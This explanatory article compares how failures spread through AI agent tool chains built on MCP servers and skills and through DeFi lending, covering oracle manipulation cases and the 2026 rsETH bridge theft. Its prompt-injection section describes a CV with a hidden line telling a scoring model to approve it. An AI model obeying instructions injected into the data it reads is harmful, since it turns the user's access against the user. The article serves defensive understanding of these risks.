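# How failures spread when AI agents combine tools and services built by strangers

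## How agents and financial contracts come to depend on strangers

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are programs or online services such as an email sender or a database. Agents often call tools that strangers wrote and that the agents' users have no practical way to inspect. Decentralised finance (DeFi) provides financial services through programs on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep synchronised without a central operator. DeFi programs also call strangers' programs, and have done so for years with real money at stake.

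AI agents and financial contracts both rely on composability, the ability of components to call and build on one another without their makers' permission. A developer can let an agent read calendars by connecting an existing tool, and the founder of a new loan market can use an existing price feed. This reliance also allows failure propagation, in which a fault or compromise in one component spreads to others that depend on it.

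### From a request to a sent email

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier's latest invoice and email it to an accountant. The agent may well reach the mailbox through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard. The application the user types into is called the host.

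Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, describe the steps. The host collects a list of tools from each connected server and gives it to the model. The model picks a tool based on its name and description and fills in the inputs. A client, the part of the host that connects to one server, sends the call. The server does the work, here by contacting Gmail, and the result goes back to the model, which may then call another tool. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, write that this loop of planning, acting and observing separates an agent from a single prompt to a model.

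A software company wrote the host, an AI company (sometimes the same one) trained the model, and Google runs Gmail, but anyone can write the MCP server that connects the host to Gmail. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools, from different servers, that all send email through Gmail, some made by organisations and some by individuals. One code repository had 1,015 stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity, and another had none. The longest any had gone without an update was 480 days.

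The permissions in this chain are mostly the user's own. The server reaches the mailbox with an access token, a credential that lets its holder act on an account, usually without a password. When Gmail checks the token, it can confirm that the user once granted access, but not who wanted this particular message sent. A server on the user's own computer usually runs with the user's rights there as well.

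The standard makes the host responsible for most of the control. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) says that the host enforces security policies and obtains the user's consent, and that a server should see neither the whole conversation nor the other servers. It also says servers should be "highly composable". Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and it allows a server's list of tools to change over time. Servers can label their tools, for example as "read-only", but hosts must not rely on these labels unless they already trust the server. The protocol's maintainers wrote on its blog in March 2026 that, in practice, most hosts treat any installed server as trusted and draw no further distinctions.

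Agents also use skills, which are installable folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent follows with its user's permissions. Users find and install skills, servers, tools and packages through public catalogues called registries. According to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills, no agent vendor ran an official registry covering all skills as of January 2026. Developers relied on community catalogues that index public code repositories.

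The numbers of published servers and skills are large, but they depend on how one counts. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported 368,754 server listings across 17 marketplaces. Many were duplicates. The listings included 124,267 distinct servers with accessible source code, which offered about 1.33 million tools. *SkillsBench* (2026) counts about 2.01 million skills, but it removes duplicates only within each source, so a skill that appears in several sources is counted several times. *Context Matters* (2026) removed duplicates across marketplaces and counted 238,180. Growth may explain part of the gap, since the *SkillsBench* data include a day in April 2026 on which developers published 33,692 new skills.

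### From a deposit to a loan

DeFi services consist of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that hold assets and run when called. *DeFi Lending* (Chiu and Danisman, 2026) reports that the largest DeFi lender, Aave, had about $34 billion in its contracts in July 2025, roughly half of all the assets in DeFi lending. Aave's borrowers are anonymous, so it cannot check their credit or take them to court. Instead, it requires them to pledge assets worth more than the loan as collateral.

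Say a borrower deposits tokens worth $1,000 in a contract that lends up to 75% of their value and sets a "liquidation threshold" of 80%. The borrower takes $700. The contract computes a health factor by multiplying the collateral's value by the threshold and dividing by the debt, which gives 1,000 × 0.80 / 700, or 1.14. If the token's price falls by 15%, the health factor drops to 850 × 0.80 / 700, or 0.97. Once it is below one, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus, a forced sale called liquidation. If the price instead halves before anyone acts, the collateral is worth $500 and the debt is still $700, so at least $200 of the loan is bad debt, meaning the collateral can no longer cover it. Chiu and Danisman found no bad debt in the current version of Aave on the Ethereum blockchain in 2024, which they credit to automatic liquidation.

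These calculations need a price, but a smart contract cannot look up anything outside its blockchain. It relies on an oracle, a service that supplies outside facts, usually prices. In *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi*, Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues (2023) point out that a false report is harder to repair here than in ordinary finance, because nobody can correct data once they are on the blockchain, and every contract that refers to the data keeps using them.

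The collateral has its own maker, and it may have come from another blockchain across a bridge. A bridge locks a token on one blockchain and issues a matching claim on another. LayerZero, a maker of bridge software, documents a version in which an escrow contract holds the original tokens and messages between the two blockchains trigger their locking and release. The claim is good only while the escrow holds the tokens that back it. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* shows that the lender had made neither the token nor the bridge involved in the April 2026 theft from Kelp DAO, which began with a forged bridge message.

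The borrower authorizes only the first step, by signing over the collateral. After that, the oracle operator is authorized to post prices, the bridge is authorized to release what is in escrow, and holders of Aave's own token vote on which assets count as collateral. The depositors whose assets the contract lends out have the most to lose, but they take no part in any individual loan.

Expert review does not necessarily cover the whole chain either. When the security firm ChainSecurity audited LayerZero's token contracts, it assumed that the message-passing system underneath them was correct. ChainSecurity stated this limit openly, but a lender that reads "audited" next to a token's name learns little about the layer below.

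### Code, data, authority and value

Four kinds of thing pass between components in these chains, and a failure can travel with any of them.

The most familiar dependence is on code. Installing a server or a skill may bring a stranger's program onto the user's machine, and a smart contract that calls another contract runs code that somebody else wrote. DeFi also depends on ordinary software. OpenZeppelin, a firm that sells security services, recounts how attackers took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit without breaking into the exchange itself. They spent more than two weeks inside the systems of Bybit's wallet provider, then altered the page on which authorised signers approved transactions, so that what the signers saw differed from what they were signing.

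Data includes everything a component reads: prices, bridge messages, web pages, tool descriptions and the results of tool calls. The receiving component can easily check the data's format, but it usually needs a second source to check whether a price or an invoice is true.

Authority, the power to act, takes the form of access tokens, private keys and permissions, and it is easy to copy. A stolen access token works as well for the thief as for the owner until somebody cancels it.

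Value matters mainly in DeFi, though an agent with a wallet or a payment account can also pass it on. A token is often a claim on another asset, which can itself be a claim on something else. Aave, for example, gives depositors tokens that represent their deposits, which they can normally transfer. If the asset underlying a series of claims disappears, everyone holding a claim that depends on it takes a loss, even if no program malfunctioned.

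### When data acts as a command

Data that an agent reads can act much like code. Prompt injection is text in that data that the agent takes as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that instruction even though the recruiter meant the CV only as data.

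Older software has had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor enters on a website runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. David C argues that language models allow no such separation. The user's request, the tool descriptions and the text of an incoming email all reach the model as one sequence, from which it predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the untrusted passages or train models to give them less weight, and both measures make attacks less likely to succeed. He thinks the risk may never go away entirely and that designers should therefore limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds.

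The harm an injected instruction can do depends on which tools are connected at the time. The Model Context Protocol maintainers use programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The invoice request needs all three. Three servers, each written by a different careful developer, could supply one each, and a review of any single server would find no problem. The maintainers conclude that risk is a property of the session, not of the individual server.

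### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a component a confused deputy when someone induces it to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at the computing company Tymshare. Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

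The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy insists that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler permission to write in the directory. Finding the mistake would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. His remedy was to tie each permission to the specific file it was meant for, so that the compiler could not use its own authority to carry out a customer's request.

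An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding the user's access tokens is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. So is a bridge contract that releases tokens on a forged message, or a lending contract that pays out against a false price. In each case the permission checks succeed because the component making the request has the authority to make it. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists the confused deputy among the risks for servers that pass requests on to other services. David C thinks the agent's case is worse than Hardy's because programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable".

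### Twenty components and a shared host

Suppose a service relies on 20 components, and each fails on a given day with probability 1%, independently of the others. The probability that all of them work is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the probability that at least one fails is about 18%. If any single failure can bring the service down, the service is much less reliable than its components. Because the failures are independent, they usually happen one at a time. The probability that all 20 components fail on the same day is 0.01^20, or 10^-40.

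Real components share hosts, code and suppliers. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 MCP servers listed as reachable over the internet. Only 76 accepted a connection, and 65 of those were on the network of one company, Cloudflare. The sample is small, dates from June 2025 and is weighted heavily towards one hosting platform, so the exact share is a poor estimate for MCP servers in general. Still, a Cloudflare outage would have cut off most of the working servers in the sample at once.

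Suppose each component still fails with probability 1%, but about half of that risk comes from one host that all 20 use and that is down with probability 0.5%. The probability of at least one failure falls to about 10%, but the probability that everything fails together rises from almost zero to one in 200. Checking the components one by one would not reveal this change, because each is as reliable as before. Sharing a host also makes spare tools less helpful than they seem. Tang and colleagues found that 98.5% of MCP tools have at least one alternative that does the same job, but an alternative on the same host goes down with the original.

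Failures also stop being independent when one causes another. A compromised server's output enters the same conversation as the output of the other 19, and text injected there can lead the agent to misuse tools that work perfectly. The 18% is then closer to the probability that the whole agent is exposed than to the probability of losing one tool. The calculation also assumes that components fail at random, but an attacker can pick the component that the most others rely on. Fifteen repositories held 51% of the 56,245 skills sampled for *@skills* (2026), which makes them obvious targets.

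## False prices in DeFi, from bZx to Bonzo Lend

If a lending contract receives a collateral price that is ten times too high, it lends ten times too much, even when its own code has no bugs. The borrower then has no reason to repay, because the loan is worth more than the collateral. Liquidation does not help, because the contract computes the health factor from the same false price, so the loan looks safe until somebody corrects the price. By then the borrower has usually moved the money, and the depositors take the loss.

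If the reported price of collateral is too low, sound loans appear undercollateralized, and liquidators can take collateral from borrowers who had posted plenty.

### bZx and the first flash-loan attacks

bZx, a lending and margin-trading service on the Ethereum blockchain, lost money to two attacks within a week in February 2020. Both relied on flash loans, which borrowers take without collateral and repay within the same transaction. A blockchain transaction can contain many steps, and either all of them take effect or none do. If the borrower has not repaid by the last step, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. The lender therefore risks almost nothing and can offer very large sums to anonymous borrowers. Flash loans have ordinary uses. A trader who sees a token selling at different prices on two exchanges can borrow, buy on one, sell on the other, repay and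 keep the difference.

The first attack, on 14 February, started with a flash loan of 10,000 ether, Ethereum's currency. The attacker used some of it to place a leveraged bet at bZx. To fill the bet, bZx had to buy a bitcoin-backed token on a thinly traded exchange, and its purchase drove the price there to about three times the going rate. The attacker had borrowed the same token elsewhere and sold it at the inflated price. The Daily Hodl (2020) put the profit at 1,193 ether and the theft at roughly $350,000. bZx had a check that should have refused the trade, but a bug kept it from running, so the attack depended on faulty code as well as a false price.

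The attack of 18 February is a clearer example. bZx took its price for sUSD, a token pegged to the dollar, from exchanges with little sUSD trading. The attacker bought sUSD with flash-loaned ether until its price on those exchanges more than doubled, then pledged about 1.1 million sUSD to bZx and borrowed about 6,800 ether. The ether was worth about $1.8 million, while the collateral was worth only about $1.1 million. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker kept about 2,400 ether, then worth about $640,000, and never repaid bZx.

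Rich traders could move thin markets before flash loans existed, but they had to risk their own money, and other traders could sell to them at the inflated price before they finished. Flash loans removed both obstacles. Chainlink's *Understanding Economic Exploits in DeFi* describes this as a general pattern in which large borrowed trades skew an exchange rate and a contract then acts on that rate. Chainlink has a commercial interest in this account because it sells price feeds that compete with taking prices from an exchange, but the bZx record supports it.

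### Mango Markets and the courts

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets without using a flash loan. Mango was an exchange on the Solana blockchain that let users borrow against the value of their trading positions. Eisenberg put about $10 million into two accounts and had them trade with each other, so that one held a large position that would gain if Mango's own token, MNGO, went up. He then bought MNGO on the three outside exchanges from which Mango's oracle took its price. MNGO rose more than tenfold within an hour. The account with that position now showed an enormous profit, Mango's contracts accepted the profit as collateral, and Eisenberg borrowed almost everything available. Once he stopped buying, the price collapsed. He later returned about $67 million under a deal with MNGO holders.

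Eisenberg argued that this was a legal trading strategy because Mango's program had permitted every step. In April 2024, a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions on 23 May 2025, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that he vacated the two commodities convictions, which left prosecutors free to consider a retrial, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud.

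Much of the ruling concerned where prosecutors had brought the case. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the government relied on two links to the Southern District of New York. A vendor working for one of the exchanges had staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried to withdraw MNGO and failed because of the false price. The judge held that neither was an essential part of Eisenberg's conduct.

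The wire fraud acquittal also rested on how Mango worked. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that pressing its "borrow" button created a duty to repay. The judge also thought Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral, because the platform measured its value automatically. Prosecutors appealed, and DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes their brief of 22 December 2025. They argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment, that Mango's user guide set conditions for keeping a loan open, and that a bank's loan-approval software is also just a program.

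Even if the acquittal stands, it does not make everything that code permits lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge considered Mango's design only when he assessed what Eisenberg did on Mango. The judge assessed Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. Prosecutors may therefore have a better chance against trades that create a false price than against a loan that exploits it. A lender that wants protection against such loans would do well to state in writing that borrowers must repay.

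### A price floor at Venus

In May 2022, a false price hurt Venus, a lender on BNB Chain, without anyone having to manipulate a market. LUNA was the companion token of TerraUSD, a stablecoin (a token meant to hold a fixed value, here one dollar). When TerraUSD lost its peg, LUNA fell from tens of dollars to less than a cent in about a week. Venus accepted LUNA as collateral and took its price from Chainlink. The Chainlink feed had a minimum price to guard against absurdly low reports, and it stopped updating at about $0.107 while the market price kept falling.

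Anyone could then buy LUNA for about a cent and use it as collateral at Venus, which valued it at $0.107. Venus said afterwards that two accounts had deposited about 230 million LUNA. It counted these tokens as about $24.6 million of collateral, and the accounts borrowed about $13.5 million against them. At a cent each, the tokens were worth $2.3 million, about $11.2 million less than the loans.

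A minimum makes sense if a very low report is most likely a mistake, because one mistaken report could trigger the liquidation of every loan backed by the token. But LUNA's price really had fallen below the minimum, so the feed gave every lender that used it a price that was too high. One of them, Blizz Finance, a smaller lender on the Avalanche blockchain, lost about $8 million.

### Bonzo Lend and the verifier

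Bonzo Lend, a lender on the Hedera blockchain, lost about $9.05 million on the night of 10 July 2026 because it relied on a price that no market or data provider had produced. It got its price for SAUCE, a small Hedera token, from a company called Supra. Anyone can submit a price to Supra's oracle if Supra's committee of signers has signed it, and a program called a verifier checks the signature. A flaw let the verifier approve a price that the committee had not signed, much as a verifier had approved a forged bridge message in the Kelp DAO theft three months earlier.

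The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026) gives the timeline in US Eastern time. At about 8:40 p.m. the attacker deposited 250 SAUCE, worth a few dollars. At 8:51 the false price appeared, about 12 orders of magnitude too high, which valued the deposit at trillions of dollars. Within seconds the attacker borrowed 6.63 million USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and 34.5 million wrapped HBAR, a version of Hedera's own currency. A legitimate update corrected the price at 9:36, and Bonzo paused its lending pool at 9:41.

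Anyone could use the false price for 45 minutes. The owner of a second wallet used it to borrow about $1 million, then contacted Bonzo and promised to return the money. Bonzo's vaults, bridge and staking products were unharmed. Supra repaired the verifier. *Bonzo Lend exploited for $9 million in oracle attack*, from Web3 is Going Just Great, reports that Bonzo announced it would reimburse users with help from the Hedera Foundation.

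BlockSec's *~$36M Lost* (2026) concludes that Bonzo's lending code worked as designed. Bonzo does not check Supra's signatures itself. It reads the latest price stored in Supra's contract, and that price was false. An audit of Bonzo's own contracts could hardly have found the flaw. The security firm Halborn had audited several of them, according to Rekt's *Bonzo Finance*, an article on a site for anonymous authors. Rekt found no record of anyone auditing the verifier. Bonzo's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded third-party contracts. Supra's chief executive, Joshua Tobkin, said the flaw had been publicly visible for two years, and his theory is that AI finally found it.

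### Averages over time

Contracts can use a time-weighted average instead of the latest price. The average gives each price a weight equal to how long it lasted:

average = (p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + …) / (t₁ + t₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the first price in the window, t₁ is the time for which it held, and so on. A transaction takes no time on the blockchain's clock, so if a trader pushes a price up and a contract reads the average within the same transaction, the new price has a weight of zero. The average would have prevented the second bZx attack, however large the flash loan. A brief spike that outlasts the transaction also has little effect. If a price doubles for 12 seconds, the time between Ethereum blocks, a 30-minute average rises by 0.7%.

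Traders with their own money can keep a price up for longer. Eisenberg bought on open markets over many minutes, so a short average would have slowed him down and raised his costs but might not have stopped him. Averages also lag behind real crashes. Suppose a token's price halves at once and stays there. Ten minutes later, the 30-minute average is still about 83% of the old price, so the contract values the collateral at about 1.7 times its worth. A longer window resists manipulation better but prolongs this error.

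### Several sources

Another defence is to take prices from several sources and use the median, the middle value when sorted. If three sources report $1.00, $1.01 and $1 trillion, the mean is about $333 billion but the median is $1.01. A false report can shift the median no further than the nearest honest report, and an attacker must control at least half of the sources to set the median to any price they choose.

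The protection depends on the sources failing separately. Mango's oracle drew on three exchanges, but MNGO traded so thinly that one buyer could push up the price on all three. Supra's committee had several signers, but that didn't help when the single program that checked their signatures was faulty. Bonzo lacked a second provider with its own verifier for SAUCE. Rekt reports that it relied on Supra alone for that token and used Chainlink only for HBAR and USDC. The auditing firm QuillAudits recommends a second source for every asset that a lender accepts as collateral. Small tokens most need a second source but are the least likely to have one, because they trade on few exchanges and few providers cover them.

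A median isn't useful with only two price sources, but a contract can compare them. Clawditor's *BonqDAO* (2023), a review of another lender's oracle failure, suggests that a lender pause or treat the price as out of date when two feeds differ by more than, for example, 5%. The lender still has to find out which feed is right, but it stops making loans in the meantime.

### Limits on sudden changes

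A contract can also reject any price that has moved too far too fast. Clawditor gives the example of a 10% maximum change within one block or one hour. Even a limit a thousand times looser would have rejected the SAUCE price. Such limits also apply to the 2026 attack on Blend, a lender on the Stellar blockchain. Bankless' *Lending Market 'Blend' Suffers $10M+ Exploit* reports that the attacker moved one token's price from $1.05 to over $100 in a single transaction and that about $10.8 million was lost.

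The limit can miss slow manipulation, and it can reject accurate prices during a real crash. A price that falls by 10% every hour loses 92% in a day, and LUNA lost more than that on 12 May 2022. A contract with the 10% limit would have overvalued LUNA during the crash, as Venus did, though for a different reason. If a contract keeps lending at the last price it accepted after a new price breaks the limit, it repeats Venus's error. Stopping new loans may turn away honest borrowers for a few hours, but that does far less harm.

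### Fresh prices and checked prices

Oracle updates normally include the time the provider posted them, so a contract can refuse to lend on a price older than a set limit. This check addresses the Venus failure, in which the LUNA feed had stopped updating, but it works only after the limit has passed. A lender that accepts prices up to a day old can lose a great deal in that day, and a shorter limit causes false alarms with feeds that post rarely when markets are calm.

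A recent price can still be false. The false SAUCE price was seconds old when the attacker borrowed against it. Clawditor also suggests that contracts use the previous report, or wait until others have had time to dispute the new one. The delay would have given Supra or Bonzo a chance to notice the false price, but it also makes contracts rely on older prices, which may be badly wrong in a crash.

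A lender that refuses a suspicious price must also decide how to handle its existing loans, because liquidators need a price too. If the contract halts liquidations along with new loans, debts can go bad during the halt.

Because each of these checks can fail, many lenders also cap how much of a token they accept as collateral, which limits borrowing even when the price is badly wrong. Venus had such a cap for THE, the token of the Thena exchange, when an attacker targeted that market in March 2026. The cap was 14.5 million tokens, but a flaw in how Venus's code counted tokens that arrived outside the normal deposit process let the attacker use 53.2 million as collateral. According to *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem*, published on Venus's forum, the attacker borrowed about $14.9 million and left Venus with just over $2 million of bad debt.

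### Whether false prices are becoming rarer

*The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*, from the security platform Immunefi, covers 460 incidents from 2020 to 2025. Flash-loan attacks caused 54% of DeFi losses in 2020 and under 1% in 2025. Immunefi credits the drop to changes in how developers write contracts, including the use of time-weighted average prices and external price feeds such as Chainlink's. It attributes 89% of the 2025 losses to flaws in the logic of individual programs.

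The fall to under 1% depends partly on how losses are classified. The exchange Balancer lost $128 million in November 2025, nearly a fifth of that year's $680 million total, and Immunefi counts the cause as a logic flaw. *How Flash Loans Amplified a Rounding Error into a $100+ Million Loss*, by Chan, Lam and Shipp, also identifies a flaw, a small rounding error in Balancer's code, but reports that the attacker used flash loans to magnify it. Flash loans supply capital, which an attacker can use to exploit a logic flaw as well as a false price.

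In *Flash in the Pan*, a peer-reviewed paper in the *Journal of Financial Crime*, Tim Hall of the University of Winchester and Remo Stieger, formerly of SyntiFi Risk Intelligence, sort 72 flash-loan attacks into 14 types, some of which manipulate a price feed while the rest exploit a program's logic. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* that Hall and Stieger scanned 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains and identified 254 successful DeFi attacks between February 2020 and July 2024. The 72 that used flash loans took $1.211 billion, about 18% of all the losses. Logic exploits caused 28% of flash-loan losses up to January 2022 and 55% from then on.

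These are shares of the money lost, not of the number of attacks, so a few large thefts dominate them. Attacks of $10 million or more account for over 88% of the losses. The largest took $197 million from the lender Euler in March 2023. In April 2022 an attacker used flash loans to win a vote at Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, causing a loss of $181 million by the paper's count. Both attacks fell in the later period, and neither depended on a false price. Together they account for almost a third of the losses over the full four and a half years. The shift may be real, but it would look much smaller without those two thefts. Price manipulation still accounted for up to 45% of flash-loan losses in the later period.

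The count of 72 is also not definitive. *FlashShield*, a paper on detecting such attacks, cites 135 reported cases as of November 2025, though over a longer period. Hall and Stieger call flash-loan attacks a significant threat but "not existential". In every half-year but one, attackers took no more than 0.5% of the money lent through flash loans.

Neither Immunefi's flash-loan figures nor the Hall and Stieger paper measures false prices directly. The losses at Mango, Venus and Bonzo Lend required no flash loan, so a count of flash-loan attacks leaves out all three. Price manipulation continued in 2026 at lenders that accept thinly traded tokens. White's *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year* describes how an attacker inflated the price of MAMO, an illiquid token, borrowed against it at the lender Moonwell and abandoned the collateral. Moonwell had already lost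 $3.7 million to oracle manipulation in November 2025 and $1.78 million to another oracle attack in February 2026.

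## How a forged bridge message left a lender with bad debt

A lender can lose money on collateral even when nobody has manipulated its price. On 18 April 2026, a thief borrowed about $193 million from Aave by pledging genuine tokens at their usual price. The thief had taken the tokens from a bridge's escrow, where they backed copies on other blockchains. Some of Aave's ordinary borrowers had pledged those copies as collateral.

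### The token and its bridge

Kelp DAO issues the token, rsETH, to people who deposit ether with it. Kelp stakes the ether (commits it to help secure Ethereum, for a reward). One rsETH was worth about 1.07 ether at the time. Owners could move rsETH to other blockchains over a bridge built with LayerZero's software. The bridge held the original rsETH in escrow on Ethereum and issued copies on the other blockchains. Owners could get the originals back by destroying the copies.

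The escrow contract cannot directly check whether somebody has destroyed a copy on another chain, so it relies on verifiers, which are services that check the other chain and sign a message if the copy was destroyed. LayerZero lets each application choose its verifiers and how many must sign. Kelp's bridge required one signature, and LayerZero ran the verifier that provided it.

### Six weeks inside LayerZero

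LayerZero dates the break-in to 6 March, when an attacker deceived one of its developers and obtained session keys, which keep a user logged in. The keys gave the attacker access to the company's cloud systems, including the servers that supplied its verifier with blockchain records. The attacker altered two of these servers to send false responses to the verifier but correct ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools, so staff watching the monitors saw no sign of trouble.

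The verifier also consulted servers run by an outside provider, which the attacker did not control. On 18 April the attacker flooded those servers with traffic, and the verifier fell back on the two corrupted ones. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) puts the flood between 17:20 and 18:40 UTC. The outside servers were there so that the verifier did not have to depend on LayerZero's own, but it kept signing when it could not reach them, so the attacker only had to make them unreachable. LayerZero stressed in its first statement that the two corrupted servers ran on separate clusters with no direct connection, but one intruder reached both, so they were less independent than they appeared.

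At 17:35 UTC the verifier signed a message stating that somebody on Unichain, one of the connected blockchains, was returning 116,500 rsETH. Nobody had destroyed any copies there. Messages on this route carry serial numbers, and Aave found that Ethereum had accepted number 308 although the last one Unichain had sent was number 307. The theft, worth about $292 million, reduced the escrow's balance from 116,723 rsETH to 223.

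LayerZero says that the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike, which it hired to investigate, attribute the attack to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group.

### From stolen tokens to borrowed ether

Within minutes the thief had spread the rsETH over seven addresses. The thief deposited 89,567 of the 116,500 tokens in Aave as collateral, partly on Ethereum and partly on Arbitrum, a separate network built on top of Ethereum. The thief used this collateral to borrow about 82,650 wrapped ether (ether in the standard token form that contracts can handle) and a small amount of staked ether.

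The largest loan was worth $121.3 million, or 92.5% of its $131.1 million collateral. A borrowing limit this high makes some sense for this pair of assets because the value of rsETH normally follows the price of ether, so the collateral and the debt shrink together when ether falls. But the limit leaves little room for a loss that affects only rsETH.

Borrowing against the rsETH let the thief turn most of its value into ether at the full price and then abandon the collateral. Selling $221 million of rsETH on an exchange would have pushed its price down, and Kelp could freeze addresses that held it.

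Kelp reacted first, pausing the bridge 46 minutes into the attack, according to Whale Alert's *Aave DAO asked to commit 25,000 ETH to coordinated rsETH recovery* (2026). LayerZero's verifier had signed a second false message, for another 40,000 rsETH worth about $99 million, but the release failed because Kelp had already frozen the receiving address. Kelp also secured 40,373 rsETH, which became the only backing for the copies. It is unclear from Aave's account how the escrow went from 223 tokens to 40,373.

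Aave began freezing its rsETH markets at 18:52 UTC, 77 minutes after the theft, according to its notice *rsETH incident* (2026). Its later report gives the time as about 19:00. The thief already had the ether, but the freeze stopped new deposits of rsETH and new loans against it on every network, so nobody could repeat the trade.

The Arbitrum Security Council, which has emergency powers over that network, acted much later and recovered more. At 03:35 UTC on 21 April, 58 hours after the theft, it moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from one of the thief's addresses to a wallet that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can unlock. The council could still seize the ether because the thief had left it on Arbitrum.

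### Two ways to divide the same loss

On 20 April, other blockchains held 152,577 copies of rsETH, but only 40,373 rsETH backed them. The other 112,204 copies, worth about $277 million at the price Aave used, had no backing. Kelp, as the issuer, had to decide who would bear the loss. Aave could only calculate what each choice would cost its depositors, and it did this for two options.

In the first, Kelp spreads the loss over everyone who owns rsETH, on Ethereum or elsewhere. Aave added the unbacked copies to the original supply of 629,689 and calculated the unbacked share:

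112,204 / (629,689 + 112,204) = 15.12%

Every rsETH then loses 15.12% of its value, and Aave ends up with $123.7 million of bad debt.

In the second, rsETH on Ethereum keeps its full value because Kelp still holds the staked ether behind it. The owners of the copies share what is left in escrow:

40,373 / 152,577 = 26.46%

Each copy loses the other 73.54%, and Aave's bad debt rises to $230.1 million.

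The missing amount in both cases is about 112,204 tokens, which is 15.12% of all rsETH or 73.54% of the copies. Aave's bad debt nearly doubles because every borrower's collateral is worth somewhat more than the loan, and Aave loses money only once the collateral is worth less than the loan.

If a lender has five $90 loans, each secured by $100 of collateral, a $75 fall in the total value of the collateral costs the lender less when it is spread evenly than when it hits one borrower. Spread evenly, it reduces each borrower's collateral by $15 to $85, so the lender is short $5 on each loan, or $25 in all. The extra $10 of collateral on each loan absorbs the other $50. If the whole loss falls on one borrower, that borrower's collateral is worth $25 against a debt of $90, and the lender is short $65, because only one loan's extra collateral absorbs any of the loss.

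Spreading the loss also passes some of it to people who own rsETH but have not borrowed against it. Aave's depositors bear about 45% of the $277 million in the first scenario and 83% in the second.

After the Arbitrum freeze, Aave recalculated both estimates of the bad debt, assuming the seized ether would go towards backing rsETH. The new estimates were $62.4 million and $162.5 million.

| | Loss spread over all rsETH | Loss confined to the copies |
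|---|---|---|
| Fall in value of affected rsETH | 15.12% | 73.54% |
| Aave's bad debt, 20 April estimate | $123.7 million | $230.1 million |
| Aave's bad debt after the Arbitrum freeze | $62.4 million | $162.5 million |
| Share of wrapped-ether deposits lost, Ethereum main market (20 April) | 1.54% | 0% |
| Same, Arbitrum | 3.11% | 26.67% |
| Same, Mantle | 9.54% | 71.45% |

Mantle, another network built on Ethereum, would have had the highest percentage loss in both scenarios, although the thief had not borrowed from Aave there. Its depositors had lent ether to other people who had pledged copies of rsETH, and Mantle had few deposits relative to those loans. In the second scenario, the thief's loans on Ethereum would have been sound, because the rsETH pledged for them would have kept its value, which was more than the debt.

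On Aave's forum, people argued about how to divide the loss fairly. Those who wanted to spread it said that Kelp and LayerZero had described rsETH as one token with a shared supply and equal redemption rights on every chain. Their opponents replied that people who used a bridge had accepted its risks, and that Kelp's terms disclaimed liability for hacks. One depositor objected that this argument did not apply to lenders on Arbitrum, many of whom had brought ether there over Arbitrum's own bridge and had never used rsETH, Kelp or LayerZero.

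### Locked in without owning rsETH

Aave pools deposits of each asset and lends them out, so depositors can withdraw only what is not on loan. The thief's loans took about 2% of the wrapped ether deposited in the main Ethereum market and about 21% on Arbitrum. Aave could have kept paying withdrawals on Ethereum after a loss of that size if most depositors had stayed.

Many depositors withdrew their money, even if they thought a loss was unlikely, because when a pool runs short, the first to withdraw get all their money back and the last take the loss. Bankless (2026) reports that depositors pulled $6.2 billion from Aave over the weekend, about 23% of its assets. By 20 April the wrapped-ether pools on Ethereum, Arbitrum, Base, Linea and Mantle each had less than $20 available. Many of the pools for USDC and USDT, the two largest dollar stablecoins, also ran out of funds to withdraw. Depositors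 also left lenders that had little or no part in the incident. Morpho, a competing lender, lost 9% of its deposits, and JupLend, on the Solana blockchain, lost 8%.

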